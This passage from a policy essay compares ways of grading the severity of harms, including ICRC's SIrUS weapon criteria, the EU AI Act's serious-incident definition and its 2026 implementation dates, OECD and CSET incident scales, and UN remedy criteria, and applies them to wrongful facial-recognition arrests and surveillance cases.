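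The first step is to identify which of the victim's interests a typical case of the crime affects. They listed four: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, and privacy and autonomy. The second step is to ask how far the crime reduces the victim's standard of living, which they used in a broad sense that includes health and dignity as well as money. There are four levels:

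- **Subsistence:** survival with basic human functions, but no satisfactions.
- **Minimal well-being:** a minimal level of comfort and dignity.
- **Adequate well-being:** an adequate level of both.
- **Enhanced well-being:** a quality of life significantly above adequate.

Crimes that threaten subsistence are the most serious, and those that affect only enhanced well-being are the least serious. The same levels apply to all four interests, so a judge can compare a beating with an invasion of privacy without putting a monetary value on either.

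Detention can rate as a severe harm under this method. Months in an overcrowded cell affect all four interests, and it would be hard to argue that the prisoner still has even minimal comfort and dignity. Losing an eye mostly affects physical integrity, and could count as a loss of minimal or of adequate well-being, depending on who is judging. The two harms might therefore get the same grade, and the method wouldn't provide a way to tell which was worse.

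The method also grades typical cases, so it would miss the home that Angela Lipps says she lost while she was in jail. It is meant for crimes against individual people and doesn't cover what a whole town loses when nobody dares to criticise an official. It also doesn't reduce sentencing to looking up a number. *Straffvärde* (Asp and von Hirsch, 1999), an article on how Swedish courts should assess the seriousness of crimes, warns that tables of lower-court practice give too schematic a picture of reality.

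### The Red Cross's numbers for excessive injury

International humanitarian law forbids weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", but nobody had agreed how much injury was superfluous. The International Committee of the Red Cross tried to set numerical limits using medical data, in a project led by the surgeon Robin Coupland and called SIrUS after the initials of that phrase. Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* presents extracts from the report that the Red Cross published in September 1997.

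Under the proposal, a weapon would fail if its design foreseeably caused any one of these effects:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25 percent of casualties before they reached hospital, or more than 5 percent in hospital;
- wounds of the worst grade in the Red Cross's classification, which combine a large skin wound with a deep cavity or a shattered bone;
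- effects for which there was no well-recognised and proven treatment.

The baseline was the known effects of conventional weapons, as the ICRC's short film *The SIrUS project* (1998) explains. Only the second criterion counts deaths. A weapon that blinded everyone it hit but killed nobody would fail the first criterion, as would the lasers that the CCW had just banned. In *The SIrUS Project*, Coupland and Herby (2000) also worried about future weapons whose beams and waves might cause depression or convulsions.

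Chile's police pellets are a harder case because they destroy an eye only if they happen to hit one. A manufacturer could therefore argue that blindness was not a specific effect of the design.

Military lawyers, especially in the United States, objected that the legal test weighs suffering against military need, which a medical table leaves out. They also argued that an ordinary, lawful weapon might fail the mortality test, since a heavy shell kills most of the people close to it. Finally, much of the data came from Red Cross hospitals, which see many civilians, often don't know what weapon caused a wound, and never see those who die on the way. The same problem makes the studies of rubber bullets hard to interpret.

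The first objection is right about the law, since the word "unnecessary" implies a comparison with some need. The Red Cross later suggested that governments treat the criteria as a first step, then weigh a weapon's military usefulness against its effects and look for less harmful alternatives. This suggestion did not win enough support, and after a meeting of government experts in January 2001, the Red Cross withdrew the project and concentrated on helping states review the legality of new weapons by their own procedures. The World Medical Association had backed the project in its *WMA Resolution on The SIrUS Project* (1998), which it rescinded in 2008.

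### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the Act's definitions, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of AI that causes at least one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) someone's death, or serious damage to their health;
- (b) a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that nobody can reverse;
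- (c) a breach of duties in EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) serious damage to the environment or to property.

One death or serious injury is enough. Unjustified detention and surveillance can come under (c), because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects liberty, private life and personal data. Unlike the other three points, (c) doesn't include the word "serious", so on a literal reading a single wrongful arrest could count.

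The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) rejects that reading. It argues that the reporting duty covers only serious incidents, so authorities should hear only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The draft thus sets a different minimum for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Floor in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Death | One person |
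| Health | One person who, for example, needs hospital treatment or loses a bodily function, even temporarily |
| Infrastructure | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Fundamental rights | Significant interference on a large scale |
| Property | Damage that makes something unusable and exceeds 5 percent of its purchase price |
| Environment | Serious harm, judged by its extent, duration and reversibility |

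Oddly, these floors could make it reportable when an AI system wrecks a machine but not when one innocent person spends a month in jail. The draft gives the example of a biometric system that "frequently wrongly identifies" people of different ethnic backgrounds, so the pattern behind the American false arrests would probably qualify, but each arrest by itself would not. An arrest might still qualify through its effect on health, because the draft counts a psychological disease that interferes with day-to-day functioning. That is broader than the "bodily injury" in SB 53's incident list.

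The definition also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, through a person's decision. In one of the draft's examples, software misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. A detective who relies on a false match is in much the same position. But the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users, so a supplier could argue that the detective's failure to check an alibi was such an error. It would be difficult to call that error unexpected after more than a dozen known arrests of this kind.

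ICE's risk tool is harder to fit under the definition because the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and ICE removed the release recommendation on purpose. If a European agency did the same, it might break detention law without causing any "incident or malfunctioning" for the supplier to report.

### Bans, the high-risk list and the military exclusion

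The Act also bans some uses outright, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Several concern policing and surveillance:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits;
- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage;
- sorting people by their biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race or religion;
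- identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement.

The ban on live identification by police has exceptions. Police may use it to find abducted or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority. The ban doesn't cover searches of old footage, so it would not have stopped the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

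The Act instead lists such searches as high-risk uses, which are legal under conditions. The text that AGORA reproduces requires two competent people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police and border agencies if they consider it disproportionate. The check may achieve little, since two analysts and a manager had approved the match in Porcha Woodruff's case. Police who search recorded images must also report their use of these systems to regulators every year. This may achieve more, because the reports are much like the regular counts that would help to expose false arrests.

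The high-risk list includes software that assesses the risk posed by someone who has entered the country, which describes ICE's tool well. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and one of its recitals excludes systems that merely execute rules written by people. A points table that officials filled in by hand and a program that miscalculates release dates may therefore not be AI systems under the Act. The simple "if A, then B" rules in Xinjiang's platform might fall outside it too.

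The list of high-risk police uses also omits force, and mostly covers evidence, profiling and risk assessment. A police drone that sprayed tear gas would be covered only if it also did something on the list, such as recognising faces.

Finally, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The exclusion makes some sense, because EU countries keep control of their own national security, but it leaves out some of the gravest cases. If a European army ran a face recognition checkpoint like Hebron's purely for military purposes, neither the AI Act nor the Geneva description of autonomous weapons would cover it. The Act still covers ordinary policing, so a government has a reason to describe surveillance of its own citizens as national security. Courts could reject that label, but only after someone discovered the programme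 and sued.

### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act is not yet in effect. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the amended dates.

| Part of the Act | Date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, including those on policing and biometrics | In force since 2 February 2025 |
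| Ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including policing, borders and biometrics | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
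| Military, defence and national security systems | Excluded |

The duty to report serious incidents starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the July amendments did not move that date. But the duty binds only suppliers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed rules. This seems to mean that suppliers of police software do not have to report incidents before December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft after the July changes.

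Since August 2025, the largest AI developers have had a separate duty to report serious incidents involving their general-purpose models. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with such a mandate in July 2025. For these companies, the EU's definition of a serious incident is already wider than California's because it covers violations of rights as well as injuries. The duty doesn't help someone whom police misidentify using a small, specialised program.

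### Incident scales

The OECD has tried to give governments common terms for AI incidents, and its definitions form a rough scale of severity. A hazard could cause harm, an incident actually causes harm, and a serious incident causes death or another serious harm. The most severe category is an "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares these terms with the Act's.

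A violation of human rights is an incident on the OECD's scale, and a "serious violation" is a serious incident. The OECD doesn't require many victims, so one long wrongful detention could qualify. Its definition covers the "use" of an AI system as well as its malfunction, so it could include ICE's deliberate change of settings, if the tool counts as AI. It also covers a "series of events", which could include a run of false arrests in different cities. Xinjiang's surveillance might count as a disaster, although the definition of a disaster seems written for societies whose institutions are trying to cope with the damage, not causing it.

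Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a more explicit scale to classify many early entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Its five grades ran from negligible to critical. "Moderate" harm included injuries without deaths and material effects on civil liberties. "Severe" harm included a few deaths or grave injuries, or significant disruption of civil liberties across a region or country. On this scale, a wrongful arrest would be moderate and a national surveillance programme would be at least severe.

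CSET's scale has no weights, but putting different harms in the same grade implies a kind of exchange rate between them. Harm to civil liberties has to extend across a whole region to get the same grade that a single death can. The OECD avoids this by defining each kind of harm separately, but it doesn't define "serious", so two officials could easily classify the same detention differently.

### Three cases under the UN criteria

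The UN's three criteria can be applied to a protester in Chile who lost an eye, to Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail after a false match, and to Uyghurs living under surveillance outside the camps.

| | Scale | Scope | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded protester | Grave, permanent loss of sight in one eye | One person, though Chile had hundreds | Money and care, but no restored sight |
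| Wrongful week in jail | Serious, and worse if the person loses a job or needs medicine | One person, plus family | Release, compensation and a cleared record, but no return of the week |
| Population under surveillance | From slight to grave, depending on the person | Millions | Officials could remove the cameras and data, but not undo years of fear and lost contact |

If one harm is at least as bad as another on all three criteria and worse on at least one, it ranks higher however the criteria are weighted. By this test, the protester's lost eye ranks above Reid's week in jail. Each case directly harmed one person, but most people would consider losing an eye graver, and no remedy can restore the sight. A death ranks above the lost eye by the same test.

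The test doesn't settle which harm is more severe when the criteria conflict. Surveillance in Xinjiang affects millions more people than the pellet did, but many of them each suffer less than the protester did. A company or regulator has to decide whether scope should outweigh scale, and the principles include no rule for deciding. The same problem arises in comparing a thousand people jailed by police for a month with one person blinded by them.

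The third criterion is also open to disagreement. The $200,000 Reid received looks like a remedy, but Judge Hellerstein, in the New York case about ICE, treated the loss of liberty as irreparable. Both views are reasonable. The UN guide's test, whether victims can return to an equivalent position, suggests that a week in jail is usually more remediable than a lost eye, but that months in jail may not be if the person loses a home as a result.

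A less severe harm can be more urgent. Officials should help someone who is wrongly detained before a protester whose wounds doctors have already treated, because each day of delay makes the detention worse and a quick release prevents most of the harm. A death-based rule doesn't give officials this reason to act quickly.

### Vague terms and separate floors

Critics say severity scales based on rights are too vague to enforce. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the EU's definition of a serious incident, whose undefined terms make it hard for companies to design reporting procedures. The complaint is fair, because a company can't check whether interference with rights was "significant" and "on a large scale" until someone supplies numbers. It can check whether 50 people have died, which is one of the better reasons for casualty thresholds. Vagueness can also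 hurt victims. The Act set no minimum for breaches of rights, and the Commission's draft then set a high one.

Legislators could instead set a precise floor for each kind of harm. For example, a law could require a report whenever an automated system contributes to any of the following:

- a death;
- the permanent loss of an eye, a limb or the use of an organ;
- the detention of the wrong person for more than 24 hours;
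- restrictions on the movement of more than 1,000 people without individual court orders.

Putting an event on the list means only that it deserves a report, so nobody has to decide how many days in jail equal the loss of an eye. SIrUS worked the same way, since one criterion was enough for a weapon to fail, and SB 53 already has separate limits for casualties and property.

The numbers would still be arbitrary. A 24-hour minimum would include Robert Williams, who was held for 30 hours, but exclude Woodruff, who was held for ten hours while eight months pregnant. However, legislators often set such thresholds, and they could easily write a lower minimum for pregnant or sick detainees. Harm from surveillance is the hardest kind to measure, so the example counts restrictions on movement rather than fear. This measure would miss people who stop speaking to their neighbours but can still travel.

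Low floors also produce more reports, and the Commission defends its filter partly on the grounds that authorities could otherwise receive many that need no action. A law could deal with this by setting low floors for reports and higher ones for investigations or penalties. But a regulator with ten investigators and a hundred reports must still choose between a blinded protester and a wrongly jailed family, which requires the comparison that the floors had made unnecessary. The regulator can use the UN criteria to make some of those choices but must rely on judgement for the rest.

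Separate floors can also miss an event that does several kinds of damage. If the floors were 50 casualties, $1 billion and 10,000 detentions, a failure that injured 40 people, cost $800 million and put 8,000 people in jail would reach none of them. Adding a rule that 80 percent of one floor plus 80 percent of another is enough would treat 40 casualties and 8,000 detentions as interchangeable, which is an exchange rate again. A simpler solution is to let the regulator demand a report on any event that comes close to two or more floors, and publish its reasons for doing so.
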